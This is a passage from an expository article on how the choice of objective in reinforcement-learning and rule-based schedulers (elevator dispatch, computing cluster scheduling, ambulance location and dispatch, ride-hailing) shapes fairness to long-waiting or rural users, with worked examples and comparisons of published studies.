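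Unfamiliar traffic does not seem to be the main cause of the long waits. The network had inputs for the down buttons but none for the up buttons, so the agents could not observe that someone in the lobby wanted to go up. A fixed rule made upward-moving cars stop for such calls. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the gap between the agents and FIM should have widened when Crites and Barto doubled the upward traffic. Instead, the agents left 2.40% to 2.49% of riders waiting over a minute, compared with 3.10% for FIM.

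Crites and Barto do not report waiting times by floor or direction, so the long waits may have been in the lobby or upstairs, where cars arrived late after carrying people up. Because they also did not train an agent on the plain mean wait, it is unclear how much of the fairness came from squaring and how much from better control in general.

### Plain, squared and cubed waits compared

Wan, Lee and Shin (2024), in *Traffic pattern-aware elevator dispatching via deep reinforcement learning*, made the missing comparison between cost signals by training three agents on afternoon traffic in a simulated building with 20 floors and 4 cars. The cost rate for each waiting rider was constant for the first agent, proportional to the time waited so far for the second, and proportional to the square of that time for the third. Apart from discounting, the agents therefore minimised plain, squared and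 cubed waits respectively. The cubed version corresponds to Crites and Barto's signal.

| Training cost | Mean wait (s) | Longest wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wait | 21.99 | 248 ± 43 |
| Squared wait | 22.00 | 222 ± 27 |
| Cubed wait | 22.29 | 203 ± 29 |

Training on cubed instead of plain waits shortened the longest wait by 18% and raised the mean wait by 1.4%. Each row averages ten simulated days. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gap in longest waits is nearly three standard errors between plain and cubed costs, but about 1.6 between plain and squared costs. Wan and colleagues also trained only one agent per cost, so luck in training may account for part of the difference. They used the squared version in their later experiments as a compromise between a low mean wait and fairness.

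In those experiments, shared parameters caused a different kind of neglect. A single network trained on the whole day had a mean wait of 25.4 seconds in the afternoon rush, compared with 22.0 for a network trained only on that rush. Wan and colleagues attribute such losses to conflicting updates, where the period with the larger updates can override another. To prevent this, they divide the day into ten periods and draw the same number of training examples from each. When two periods' updates conflict, they also remove the conflicting part, a technique called *gradient surgery*. With both changes, the afternoon mean fell to 21.5 seconds and the whole-day mean fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Equal sampling is itself a form of weighting, and because the changes were made together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

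### A university building with quiet nights

A newer controller goes back to penalising waiting time instead of its square. *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet, 2025) simulated the 6 elevators and 15 floors of a building at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, using button presses recorded in June 2023. Whenever someone calls an elevator, the agent decides which cars to send. It loses 0.1 points a second for every passenger who is waiting or riding, no matter how long they have already waited, and gains 2 points when a passenger boards and 2 more when they arrive. It also loses 0.1 points a second for each moving car and 10 points when a car arrives full.

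The agent saved about 2 seconds per passenger, or roughly 10%, compared with a rule still used in many commercial systems, though it used more energy. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet report averages, so it is unclear whether the passengers with the longest waits also saved time.

One variant decided separately whether to send each of the six elevators, and occasionally sent none. Unlike the refused calls in the shuttle example, this was not encouraged by the cost function. Each failure carried a penalty of 100 points, as much as keeping one passenger waiting for 1,000 seconds. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet attribute the failures to poor coordination between the six decisions. Their better variant chose from 41 combinations of one to three cars, so it always sent at least one.

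Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet first discounted by elapsed time, which caused problems in quiet hours. Their simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a second, with an average of 328 steps between decisions. A discount factor of 0.95 over an average gap requires a factor of about 0.99984 per step (they print 0.99999, which would not give 0.95). Over an hour without a call, this shrinks to about 0.004, so the agent has almost no reason to position the cars where the next caller will need them. At busy times, when the next call may come a tenth of a second later, the factor is almost 1. The network therefore had to learn estimates that included anywhere from nearly none to nearly all of the future, depending on the decision, and this made learning unstable.

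A fixed factor of 0.95 per decision, whatever the time elapsed, gave better rewards and shorter waits. It also makes the weight of a minute's waiting depend on how busy the elevators are. On a quiet night with no other calls, the minute counts in full. At a peak with a call every 3 seconds, waiting that occurs a minute later is 20 decisions away and counts for only 36%. Crites and Barto had called a constant factor inadequate for elevators and discounted by elapsed time, but in their rush hour a new rider arrived about every 5 seconds, so they had no long gaps to deal with.

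Besides the difficulty with discounting, the agent sent surprisingly many cars per call in the late evening, and Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet suspect that it had too few examples from those hours. Training reused the same 27,684 recorded decisions about 361 times each, which added no new night-time calls. Sending extra cars wastes energy but doesn't necessarily make anyone wait longer, so the extra cars are weak evidence of poor service at night.

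### Limits on the longest waits

Total waiting time remains a common target. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes an elevator task whose goal is to minimise the total wait of all transported passengers. Some people in the simulation take the stairs. If the score follows the stated goal, these people don't count towards it, much like the riders who gave up on the shuttle.

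Zhang, Zhang and Zou, writing in the journal *Machines* in 2026, instead constrain the longest waits directly. Before the elevators run, a planning stage rejects operating modes whose *conditional value-at-risk* is too high. This is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the longest 5% of waits. A learning agent then makes small adjustments within the remaining modes, and the system blocks actions that would break the limits. In simulated morning peaks and surges after events, the risk of very long waits fell. Removing the planning stage's risk check made the longest waits worse, and removing the block on actions led to more violations of the limits. When some elevators are out of service, the method allows a limited increase in the longest waits to meet the overall service target and recover faster.

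## Computing clusters that keep large jobs waiting

A shared computing cluster is a set of linked computers, called nodes, with a scheduler that decides which waiting jobs to start and when. A job can be large because it runs for a long time, sometimes days, or because it needs many nodes at once. Long jobs tend to wait because a scheduler that minimises an average can lower it more by running short ones first. Wide jobs, which need many nodes, can wait for months under very different objectives if the scheduler never sets nodes aside for them.

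A job's *response time* is the time from its arrival to its completion, and its *slowdown* is response time divided by running time. An 8-minute wait gives a 2-minute job a slowdown of 5 and a 2-hour job a slowdown of 1.07. A scheduler that minimises mean slowdown therefore gives a minute of waiting 60 times as much weight for the 2-minute job as for the 2-hour job.

### Why an average favours short jobs

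Suppose a 1-minute job and a 10-minute job arrive together at a single machine. If the short job goes first, they finish after 1 and 11 minutes, a mean of 6. If the long job goes first, they finish after 10 and 11 minutes, a mean of 10.5. There is one job of each kind, so the advantage of running the short job first does not depend on long jobs being rare.

*Shortest remaining processing time* (SRPT) extends this idea to jobs that arrive at different times. The machine always works on the job with the least running time left, and pauses it if a shorter one arrives. A 1968 proof showed that SRPT minimises mean response time on a single machine, according to *SRPT for Multiserver Systems* by Grosof, Scully and Harchol-Balter. With several machines, it is not always the best rule. *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (2025) proves that a modified rule has a lower mean response time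 at every load.

The usual objection to SRPT is that it may starve long jobs. *PSBS* (2014) notes that a long job may never run if short ones keep arriving, though this seems to be rare in practice. Starvation would be permanent only if shorter jobs took up all of the machine's time. If they need only 40% of it, the machine will repeatedly run out of short jobs and return to the long ones.

Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001), in *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, dispute the belief that SRPT lowers mean response time by treating long jobs unfairly. They compare SRPT with *processor sharing*, which divides the machine equally among the jobs present and gives jobs of every length the same expected slowdown. Their model has one machine, with random arrivals and random job lengths. They focus on *heavy-tailed* lengths, where a very small share of the jobs accounts for much of the work, and find that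 SRPT is only slightly unfair to long jobs.

Heavy tails help most long jobs, because these are still short compared with the very longest. If the longest 1% of jobs account for half of the work, a job at the 99th percentile gives way to only half of the work under SRPT, whereas under processor sharing it competes with all of it. Harchol-Balter, Crovella and Park (1998), in *The Case for SRPT Scheduling in Web Servers*, therefore consider starvation a real concern where job lengths vary less, but not for web requests.

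The load matters too. Harchol-Balter (2013), in *Scheduling*, proves an "All-Can-Win" theorem. If jobs need at most half of the machine's time, the expected response time for jobs of every length is no longer under SRPT than under processor sharing, whatever the mix of lengths.

Above that load, some jobs may lose. Suppose that four jobs in five run for 1, 2 or 3 time steps, and the rest for 10 to 15 steps, with each length in a group equally likely. At a load of 90%, standard queueing formulas give these expected response times, in steps:

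| Job length | First come, first served | Processor sharing | SRPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 49 | 100 | 21 |
| 14 | 53 | 140 | 81 |
| 15 | 54 | 150 | 214 |
| Mean of all jobs | 43 | 41 | 16 |

Only the 15-step jobs, which make up one in thirty, take longer under SRPT than under processor sharing. At 70% load, even they finish slightly sooner under SRPT, in 49 steps instead of 50. At 90% load, 14-step jobs take about one and a half times as long under SRPT as under first come, first served, and 15-step jobs take four times as long. Whether SRPT is unfair to long jobs therefore depends partly on which policy it is compared with.

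For extremely long jobs, the choice of rule matters less. *Understanding the slowdown of large jobs in an M/GI/1 system* (2002) covers all *work-conserving* rules, which never leave the machine idle while a job is waiting. As a job's length grows without limit, its slowdown under any such rule converges to at most 1/(1 − load), which is 10 at a load of 90%. This bound, like the results in the table, requires a load below 100%.

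A scheduler can also rule out starvation directly. *PSBS* describes a method that simulates processor sharing in the background and runs jobs in the order they would finish in that simulation. Every job eventually finishes in the simulation, so every job eventually runs on the real machine. If the scheduler knows the exact job lengths, the mean response time stays close to that of SRPT.

### DeepRM and the jobs it held back

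*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) trained an early learned scheduler, DeepRM, on the mix of job lengths in the table. DeepRM managed a simulated cluster with two resources, such as processors and memory. Each job needed 25% to 50% of one resource and 5% to 10% of the other, so several jobs could run together. The scheduler could not pause a job after starting it.

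DeepRM used a *policy-gradient* method. A small neural network assigned a probability to each possible action, and the scheduler sampled its actions from those probabilities. Training made an action more likely if it led to a higher total reward than in other runs on the same jobs. At every time step, each unfinished job of length T added 1/T to the cost, so a job's total cost equalled its slowdown. Delaying a 2-step job by one step therefore added six times as much cost as delaying a 12-step job by one step.

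At 110% load, DeepRM held back a job in 23.4% of time steps even though the job would have fitted on the cluster. About 99.5% of these jobs were long. Tetris*, a hand-written rule, favours short jobs and tight packing but starts any job that fits. Short jobs had a much lower slowdown under DeepRM than under Tetris*, while long jobs had a higher one.

Leaving capacity idle can make sense because a long job, once started, blocks later arrivals until it finishes. In *Reducing Average Job Completion Time for DAG-style Jobs by Adding Idle Slots*, Duan and Wu work out when idling lowers the mean completion time for two jobs on one machine. If the long job arrives first, delaying it helps when the short job will arrive within half the difference between the two jobs' lengths. For jobs of 12 and 2 steps, the short job must arrive within 5 steps.

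Suppose the short job arrives 2 steps after the long one. If the long job starts at once, each job takes 12 steps from arrival to completion. If the machine waits, the short job takes 2 steps and the long one 16, which lowers the mean from 12 to 9. Repeating Duan and Wu's calculation for mean slowdown doubles the limit, from half the difference in length to the whole difference. Holding back the 12-step job then lowers the mean slowdown if the short job will arrive within 10 steps.

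Mao and colleagues say that holding jobs back is the optimal strategy for mean slowdown under heavy load, because the workload has four times as many short jobs as long ones. They did not compute the optimum, so this is an interpretation of what DeepRM learned. The two-job example also suggests that rarity is only part of the explanation. Having more short jobs makes one more likely to arrive soon, but the gain from serving it first comes from its short length and from the way slowdown divides by that length.

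This capacity trade-off depends on the objective. Mao and colleagues also trained DeepRM to minimise mean completion time, with a penalty of one unit per step for each unfinished job. The table compares both versions with Tetris* and a shortest-job-first rule at 130% load.

| Scheduler | Mean slowdown | Mean completion time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, trained on slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM, trained on completion time | 4.16 | 15.08 |
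| Tetris* | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |

Training on slowdown gave the lowest mean slowdown but a longer mean completion time than any of the other three. The extra delay must have fallen mainly on long jobs, whose slowdown rises little with each step of delay.

The experiments show long waits rather than starvation. Short jobs made up about 39% of the work, so at 110% load they needed 43% of the cluster and left 57% for long jobs, which needed 67%. In an unlimited run, the backlog would have grown under any scheduler. But each experiment lasted only 50 steps, and Mao and colleagues report slowdown by job length, not the longest wait.

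Duan and Wu later let a learned scheduler insert idle time before parts of a job and gave it new information about each job's structure. Together, these changes reduced mean completion time on artificial workloads from 55.0 to 46.3 seconds. To prevent starvation, they allowed at most one idle period before each part, so the scheduler could not keep postponing the same work.

### Reserving nodes for a wide job

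A wide job may fail to start even if the scheduler would run it as soon as enough nodes were free. Suppose a cluster has 10 nodes, 6 of them busy for the next 3 hours, and the first job in the queue needs all 10. If the scheduler starts any job that fits, a narrow 5-hour job may take the 4 free nodes. When the other 6 nodes become free after 3 hours, another narrow job may take those. The wide job can start only when all 10 nodes are free at once, which may not happen while narrow jobs keep arriving.

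*Reservation* prevents this by setting aside future time on the nodes, and *backfilling* makes use of them in the meantime:

1. The scheduler finds that the first job in the queue does not fit. It works out from users' estimates when enough nodes will be free. Each estimate is an upper limit, because the scheduler stops any job that exceeds it.
2. It reserves all 10 nodes for the wide job from the earliest possible time, 3 hours from now.
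3. It looks further down the queue for jobs that can use the 4 free nodes without delaying the reservation. A 4-node job of 2 hours may start, but a 4-node job of 5 hours may not.
4. When the reserved time comes, the wide job starts.

If no waiting job is short enough to fill the gap, 4 nodes stand idle for up to 3 hours. The reservation keeps them free for a wide job that is already waiting, whereas DeepRM kept capacity free for short jobs that had yet to arrive.

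### The 170-day wait on Theta

In 2022, Fan, Li and colleagues introduced *DRAS*, a learned scheduler with built-in reservation and backfilling. They tested it in simulation on 21 months of job records from Theta, a supercomputer with 4,360 nodes available for ordinary jobs. The scheduler's network selects jobs to start from the 50 at the front of the queue until it picks one that needs more nodes than are free. DRAS reserves nodes for that job, and the network then chooses which other jobs to backfill.

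| Scheduler | Which job it starts | Reserves nodes? | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with backfilling | The one that arrived first | Yes | 13 days |
| DRAS (four versions) | Learned choice | Yes | 14 to 20 days |
| Optimization | The set with the highest immediate score | No | About twice as long as DRAS |
| BinPacking | The widest that fits | No | 95 days |
| Decima-PG | Learned choice | No | 170 days |
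| Random | Any that fits | No | 170 days |

Most of the starvation seems to come from wide jobs never having enough free nodes to start, rather than from training a scheduler on an average. The longest wait under Decima-PG was 170 days, but it was just as long under Random, which has no objective. BinPacking left a job waiting for 95 days, even though it always starts the widest job that fits. Under all three schedulers, wide jobs waited noticeably longer than narrow ones. With reservations the difference was small, even under first come, first served, which does not learn.

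The score that Fan and colleagues used for Theta also makes it unlikely that the average caused the starvation. It has three equally weighted parts: how long the selected jobs have waited compared with the longest wait in the queue, how wide they are, and how much of the machine is in use. Starting a whole-machine job that had waited longest would earn the maximum score. DRAS and Optimization both used this score. For Cori, another supercomputer in the study, Fan and colleagues used a reward meant to minimise the mean wait, but their analysis of starvation covers only Theta.

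Decima-PG's objective is less clear, because Fan and colleagues do not state its reward outright. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original Decima, which minimised mean completion time. It scheduled data-processing jobs made up of many small tasks that don't all have to run at once, so it had less need for reservations. Fan and colleagues removed the part of Decima that reads each job's structure and applied the rest to jobs that need all their nodes at the same time. If they kept the original objective, it may have contributed to the 170-day wait. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how Decima treats the jobs it was designed for.

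Optimization used the same score as DRAS but made no reservations, which helps to separate the effect of the objective from that of lacking reservations. Its longest wait was much shorter than Random's, so the objective probably does matter. That wait was still about twice as long as the longest under DRAS, but reservations may not explain the whole difference, because DRAS also learned to plan ahead, whereas Optimization maximised only the immediate score. Each figure is a single longest wait from one set of records, and one unusual job could change any of them.

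The Theta score would also be weak protection against starvation by itself. Its waiting term is a ratio with a maximum of 1, so passing over the oldest job lowers the reward by at most a third of a point per decision, however long the job has waited. Abandoning a job can then be optimal, as with the shuttle's capped waiting cost. A reservation constrains what the scheduler may do next, however small the reward for keeping to it. DRAS still chooses which of the 50 jobs gets the reservation, which may be why its longest waits are slightly longer than under first come, first served.

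### Rare jobs that use much of the machine

Even with reservations, some learned schedulers kept wide jobs waiting longer than others. The four versions of DRAS had the same reward and reservation mechanism but used different learning algorithms. The longest wait for a wide job was 460 hours under the version based on Q-learning and less than 300 under the one based on PPO, a newer policy-gradient method. The longest waits for narrow jobs were similar under both, at 320 and 325 hours. The extra delay for wide jobs under Q-learning therefore came from the learning method rather than the objective.

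A shortage of large jobs in the training data may also have been a problem. Fan and colleagues had two months of real records for training, and Theta normally received about two whole-machine, 24-hour jobs a month, so those records would contain only about four. They split the records into nine weekly sets, which were too few on their own for training to settle, and added 82 artificial sets that imitated Theta's usual pattern of jobs. They trained DRAS on simplified workloads first, then on the real weeks and finally on the artificial ones, so that it would meet average situations before rare ones. They judged this training order by total reward, so it is unclear how much the artificial jobs shortened the longest waits.

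Some of the conflict would remain even with perfect training. In September 2019, users submitted six whole-machine jobs of 24 hours each, which needed a fifth of the month's capacity. Running one early delays every other waiting job by a day, while running it late lengthens the longest wait. The Optimization method postponed these jobs. First come, first served kept the longest wait low but had the worst average waits in busy weeks. DRAS with PPO had a lower average wait than first come, first served, but a slightly higher longest wait.

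How much long and wide jobs should count depends on whether the average is taken over jobs or over computing time. Under DRAS with PPO, jobs that started through a reservation made up 9% of all jobs but used 48% of the computing time, so a mean over computing time would give them about five times as much weight as a mean over jobs.

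## Ambulances, average response time and rural calls

An ambulance service decides where its ambulances wait between calls and which one answers each call. The two decisions affect rural patients differently. If the nearest ambulance is 25 minutes from a village, no dispatcher can get one there in 5. Researchers usually judge both decisions by *response time*, the time from the call to the ambulance's arrival, and many average it over calls.

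### One ambulance between a town and a village

Suppose a single ambulance serves a town and a village at opposite ends of a road. From a base in town, it reaches patients in town in 5 minutes and patients in the village in 25. For each minute's drive that the base moves towards the village, the response in town takes a minute longer and the response in the village a minute less. Halfway along the road, both take 15 minutes. If 51% of calls come from town and the ambulance is always free when one arrives, a base x minutes from town gives

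mean response time = 0.51 × (5 + x) + 0.49 × (25 − x) = 14.8 + 0.02 × x

The mean response time is lowest at x = 0. It is 14.8 minutes with the ambulance in town and 15 with it midway, so an operator who minimises the mean keeps it in town. Because 51% of calls come from town, the other 49% have no influence on the best position. If 90% of calls came from town, the best position would be the same, but moving the ambulance midway would raise the mean from 7 minutes to 15.

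The shuttle's quiet stop did better than the village because the first few visits to it saved the most waiting. Here, each minute the ambulance's base moves towards the village saves callers there the same amount of time, so the operator has no reason to stop partway. If response times are squared, the best base with 51% of calls in town is 9.7 minutes from town, close to the middle. With 90% of calls in town, the best base is still in town.

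Many services instead measure the share of calls they reach within a target time. With a 15-minute target, an ambulance at the midway base reaches all calls in time, while one at the town base reaches only 51%. With a 12-minute target, no single base can serve both places in time, so the ambulance is based in town again.

With several ambulances, the operator must also allow for some of them being busy. Jagtenberg (2016), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning*, describes a well-known location model that assumes each ambulance is busy with probability q, independently of the others. A place with k ambulances in range then has at least one free with probability 1 − qᵏ, so each additional ambulance adds less than the one before. Suppose that 90% of calls come from town and that neither place is in range of the other. If ambulances are busy 30% of the time, the first two should go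 to town and the third to the village. If they are busy half the time, the first four should go to town and the fifth to the village. A heavier workload can therefore leave the village without an ambulance even if its share of calls has not changed.

### Choosing which ambulance to send

The usual dispatch rule is to send the closest idle ambulance. *Modeling in out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a review of the field, describes the rule as widespread among providers and researchers. The rule does not account for the next call. Sending the only ambulance near a village to a patient in town may get help to that patient a minute sooner but make the next patient in the village wait twenty minutes longer.

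Hua and Zaman (2020), in *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning*, model dispatch as an average-cost MDP. The state consists of the location of the current call and which units are busy, the action is the unit to send, and the cost is the response time. Their policy sends the unit with the lowest sum of response time to the current call and estimated future cost of having that unit busy. It sends a more distant unit than the closest one when doing so reduces the estimated future cost by more than it increases the response time to the current call.

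Hua and Zaman estimate the future costs by *temporal-difference learning*. Its updates resemble those of Q-learning, but it keeps one estimate per state instead of one per action, and it subtracts the average cost of a step instead of discounting. They estimate values just after each dispatch, when only the set of busy units matters, which reduces a problem with 15 units and 30 locations from about a million states to 32,768.

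Hua and Zaman tested the method in an imaginary region with 5, 10 and 15 randomly placed units. The learned policies had a mean response time about 3 seconds shorter than the closest-unit rule. Hua and Zaman give only the overall mean, so it is unclear whether response times in remote areas fell, rose or stayed the same. Each round of learning had 200,000 simulated steps, an average of six per state in the largest problem, and rare combinations of busy units must have had fewer. Some of the policy's choices in those states may therefore rest on very little evidence.

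### What a response-time target does to late calls

Aiming to meet a response-time target can protect a small town better than minimising the average response time. Jagtenberg simulated two towns, one with 10% of the calls and the other with 90%, and two ambulances at different bases. Ambulance 1 is closer to the large town, but ambulance 2 can also get there within the 12-minute target. Only ambulance 1 can reach the small town in time.

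When both ambulances are free, the dispatcher should send ambulance 1 to either town to minimise the mean response time, but should send ambulance 2 to the large town and keep ambulance 1 for the small one to minimise late arrivals. Patients in the large town wait longer under the second policy, but help still reaches them within the target time, so the delay causes no extra late arrivals.

Ignoring extra minutes also disadvantages patients whom no ambulance can reach in time. *Dynamic ambulance dispatching* (Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2016) applies a simple rule to a simulation of the Dutch region of Utrecht. The rule sends the idle ambulance whose absence will least reduce coverage of future calls. If any idle ambulances can meet the response-time target, it chooses only among those. If none can, it chooses among all idle ambulances, however far away they are.

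The rule reduced the share of late arrivals by 18% compared with sending the closest ambulance, but it raised the mean response time by 37%. Jagtenberg and her colleagues therefore do not claim that the rule is preferable in practice.

Jagtenberg describes similar behaviour in a policy computed by value iteration for eight ambulances in the same region. Some postcodes can be reached within the target time from only one base. If that base's ambulance is out, the next closest is the last one covering the east of the region, so the policy tends to leave it there and send one from the west. The patient will count as late either way, and the objective gives no weight to the additional delay. As in the shuttle example, the waiting cost is capped, here at 12 minutes. An operator could keep some of the benefit by adding a penalty for each minute beyond the target.

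Part of the remaining lateness comes from not knowing where the next call will be. *Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms* (Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei, 2017) compared dispatch rules with the best plan possible if every call were known in advance, in another test on a large Dutch ambulance provider. The closest-ambulance rule had about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as that plan, and a better rule had about 1.9 times as many.

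### Perfect dispatch and distant facilities

In *OPTIC-ER*, Tonwe (2025) trained a dispatch agent for Rivers State, Nigeria, where emergency facilities are concentrated around Port Harcourt and the rural north has few. The agent gets the highest reward for choosing the fastest facility and loses reward for each minute its choice is slower than that. Tonwe presents this objective as promoting equity, unlike average response time, which puts remote populations at a disadvantage.

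However, the two objectives have the same best policy in this simulation. Every facility has unlimited capacity, so sending help to one incident never delays another. Choosing the fastest facility for each incident therefore minimises both the average and Tonwe's penalty. Subtracting the fastest possible time changes the reward for an incident by the same amount whichever facility is chosen, so it doesn't change the ranking of the facilities.

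The agent was tested on 500 new incidents and chose the fastest facility in all 197 that were solvable. The other 303 do not count towards the score. The agent's input already listed how much slower each facility was than the best one, so it only had to find the entry with a gap of zero. A standard neural network with the same training did this only 2.5% of the time, which shows that a poorly suited learner can fail even at an easy choice.

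The fastest facility was still 31 minutes away on average in the 197 solvable cases, compared with 11 minutes in the training set. These times come from a road map with constant speeds and no traffic. Better dispatching cannot shorten these trips. Tonwe's system also recommends sites for new healthcare facilities, and it projects that adding one in the Khana area would reduce the average response time there from 19 minutes to 5.

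### Turning a service requirement into a price

Researchers have tried to protect rural callers in both location and dispatch decisions. Chanta, Mayorga and McLay developed a location model for rural areas with two objectives instead of one. For dispatch, McLay and Mayorga (2013) added four equity constraints to the model in *A Dispatching Model for Server-to-Customer Systems That Balances Efficiency and Equity*, according to Hua and Zaman.

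In a *constrained MDP*, such a requirement is a limit b on a second cost. If C(π) is the main cost of a policy π and D(π) the second, the problem is to

minimise C(π), subject to D(π) ≤ b

One way to solve it is to penalise D instead of forbidding it to exceed the limit b. A *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, sets the penalty per unit of D, and the agent minimises C(π) + λ × (D(π) − b). For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP in which each step's cost includes λ times its contribution to D, so the usual methods apply. The algorithm then raises λ if the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the policy is below the limit.

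Take the town and village with 90% of calls in town, and require an average response of at most 20 minutes in the village:

1. At a price of zero, the ambulance stands in town. The village response is 25 minutes, 5 over the limit, so the price rises.
2. Moving the base one minute towards the village adds 0.8 minutes to the overall mean, since 90% of callers lose a minute and 10% gain one. Until the price reaches 0.8, the ambulance therefore stays where it is.
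3. Above 0.8, the best base is at the far end, in the village. The response there falls to 5 minutes, 15 under the limit, and the price drops until the ambulance returns to town.
4. From then on, the price moves up and down around 0.8. A round in the village lowers it three times as much as a round in town raises it, so the ambulance spends one round in four in the village.

Averaged over rounds, the village response is exactly 20 minutes and the overall mean is 11, up from 7. The final multiplier on the village requirement is 0.8, meaning that each minute cut from the village's average adds 0.8 minutes to the overall mean. If 51% of calls came from town, the multiplier would settle at 0.02, and meeting the same requirement would raise the mean by only 0.1 minutes.

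The price acts as a weight on village calls that the algorithm computes. A price of 0.8 has the same effect as counting each village call nine times. If an operator set the weight by hand, a weight of 8 would change nothing, and a weight of 10 would move the ambulance to the village permanently. At a weight of 9 every position has the same cost, so no single weight guarantees the 20-minute result.

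A limit on the average response time also doesn't cap individual waits. A villager who calls while the ambulance is in town still waits 25 minutes. Placing the base 5 minutes out of town gives the same two averages, 11 minutes overall and 20 in the village, but no villager waits more than 20 minutes. An operator who wants to guarantee that maximum has to apply the limit to every response.

Sometimes no policy can meet the requirements. Wherever the ambulance stands, its response times to the two places add up to 30 minutes, so they cannot both average 12 minutes or less. If the operator sets both limits, the penalty weight for each keeps rising while the ambulance switches back and forth. The operator must then relax a limit or buy a second ambulance. Capping the penalty weights would stop the increase, but they would then act as ordinary fixed weights, and the policy could violate the limits.

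Some countries set looser limits for rural areas. Norway, for instance, has had targets of 12 minutes in urban areas and 25 in rural ones. In this example, an ambulance that always waits for calls in the town meets both targets.

### A price for a second ambulance

A recent system for cardiac arrests uses the same kind of price. Dispatchers can send two ambulances in case traffic delays one, but the second is then unavailable to the next caller. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (Lin, Long and Nguyen, 2026) describes a system that sends the second only if it could plausibly arrive more than a set number of seconds before the first. The paper calls this threshold a capacity shadow price, the time saving needed to justify taking one more ambulance out of service. It should be higher when few ambulances are free.

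Lin and colleagues tested the method on 1,160 simulated responses in north-west Hong Kong Island, using the locations of past cardiac arrests and live traffic estimates from Google. For each response, they measured how much later the first ambulance arrived than it would have on the fastest of three simulated routes. When a single ambulance was sent, chosen using only Google's estimates, the delay averaged 5.2 seconds overall and 80 seconds in the worst 5% of cases. Selective dispatch with 50% more ambulance trips reduced these figures to 2.5 and 43 seconds. Always sending an ambulance from each of the two depots, on Google's routes, gave 3.4 and 61 seconds.

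Selective dispatch therefore used the extra trips better than the simpler rule did. But the simulation counts those trips without modelling what happens to callers who might have needed the second ambulance. Both areas that Lin and colleagues tested are urban. In a region with one ambulance in town and one in a village, sending both to a cardiac arrest in town would leave the village without cover, and the threshold would need to account for that.

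### Minutes, lives and fairness

The efficiency argument for stationing ambulances near more people is that they save more lives there. Shehadeh and Snyder (2021), in *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location*, argue for equity because people have equal rights to care and because poor access leads to worse health in populations that are already vulnerable. Efficiency and equity also conflict within cities, where *Fairness and Efficiency* notes that plans for maximum coverage serve city centres better than suburbs.

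Average response time is a poor guide to how many patients survive. Lin and colleagues cite a model in which 49% of cardiac arrest patients survive with immediate resuscitation and 22% after a four-minute delay. Suppose survival keeps falling at that rate, about 18% a minute, and nobody starts resuscitation before the ambulance arrives. Then 18 patients in 100 survive if the ambulance takes 5 minutes, 2.4 if it takes 15 and 0.3 if it takes 25. The table applies these rates to the town and village.

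| Where the ambulance stands | Mean response, 51% of calls in town | Survivors per 100 | Mean response, 90% of calls in town | Survivors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in town | 14.8 min | 9.3 | 7 min | 16.2 |
| Always midway | 15 min | 2.4 | 15 min | 2.4 |
| Half the time in each place | 15 min | 9.2 | 15 min | 9.2 |
| A tenth of the time in the village | 14.8 min | 9.3 | 8.6 min | 14.8 |

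The midway base is by far the worst for survival because it brings help to everyone too late, even though it looks like a fair compromise in minutes. Alternating between the two places gives the same mean response time and also treats them equally over time, yet nearly four times as many patients survive. Squared response times would be a misleading measure here, because they treat the last minutes of a long wait as the most harmful, whereas in cardiac arrest the first minutes matter most. They may better reflect the harm of waiting for a patient in pain with a broken hip.

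The number of survivors lost by splitting the ambulance's time equally depends on the share of calls that come from town. With 51% of calls in town, equal time results in about 0.2 fewer survivors per 100 cardiac arrests than a permanent base in town, but raises a villager's chance of survival from 0.3% to 9%. A permanent base in town is hard to defend for so small a gain. With 90% of calls in town, equal time results in 7 fewer survivors per 100. Supporters of equal time must then accept more deaths overall so that villagers have the same chance as townspeople, and defenders of efficiency can reply that counting every life once is also a form of equal treatment.

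Jagtenberg and Mason, in *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing*, note that several ambulance plans may perform almost equally well overall while covering different regions. Choosing one permanently makes an arbitrary decision about who gets coverage, so they propose switching between them over time. They judge fairness by the *Bernoulli–Nash* measure, which multiplies people's individual benefits together instead of adding them, so the result is zero if anyone has no chance of timely help.

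With a 12-minute target and an ambulance that waits at either end of the road, the product is highest when the ambulance divides its time between the two places in proportion to their populations. If a tenth of the people live in the village, the ambulance spends a tenth of its time there, as in the last row of the table. This reduces the number of survivors by 1.4 per 100, compared with 7 if the ambulance splits its time equally.

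Other measures of fairness can lead to worse choices. Shehadeh and Snyder describe the worst-off criterion, which makes the worst outcome as good as possible, and the *Gini coefficient*, an index of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same outcome. The worst-off criterion selects the midway base when applied to the longest response time, but equal time in the two places when applied to each person's chance of survival. The Gini coefficient of survival chances is zero for both plans, so by itself it cannot distinguish a plan with 2.4 survivors from one with 9.2.

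## Ride-hailing trips to and from low-demand areas

A ride-hailing driver often takes the next request from wherever the last passenger got out, so a platform that matches riders with drivers also decides where its drivers will be later. After a trip to a quiet area, the driver may face a long wait or an empty drive before the next fare. An agent that maximises total income takes the lost income into account, so it may pass over riders going to such areas.

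### Scoring a trip by where it ends

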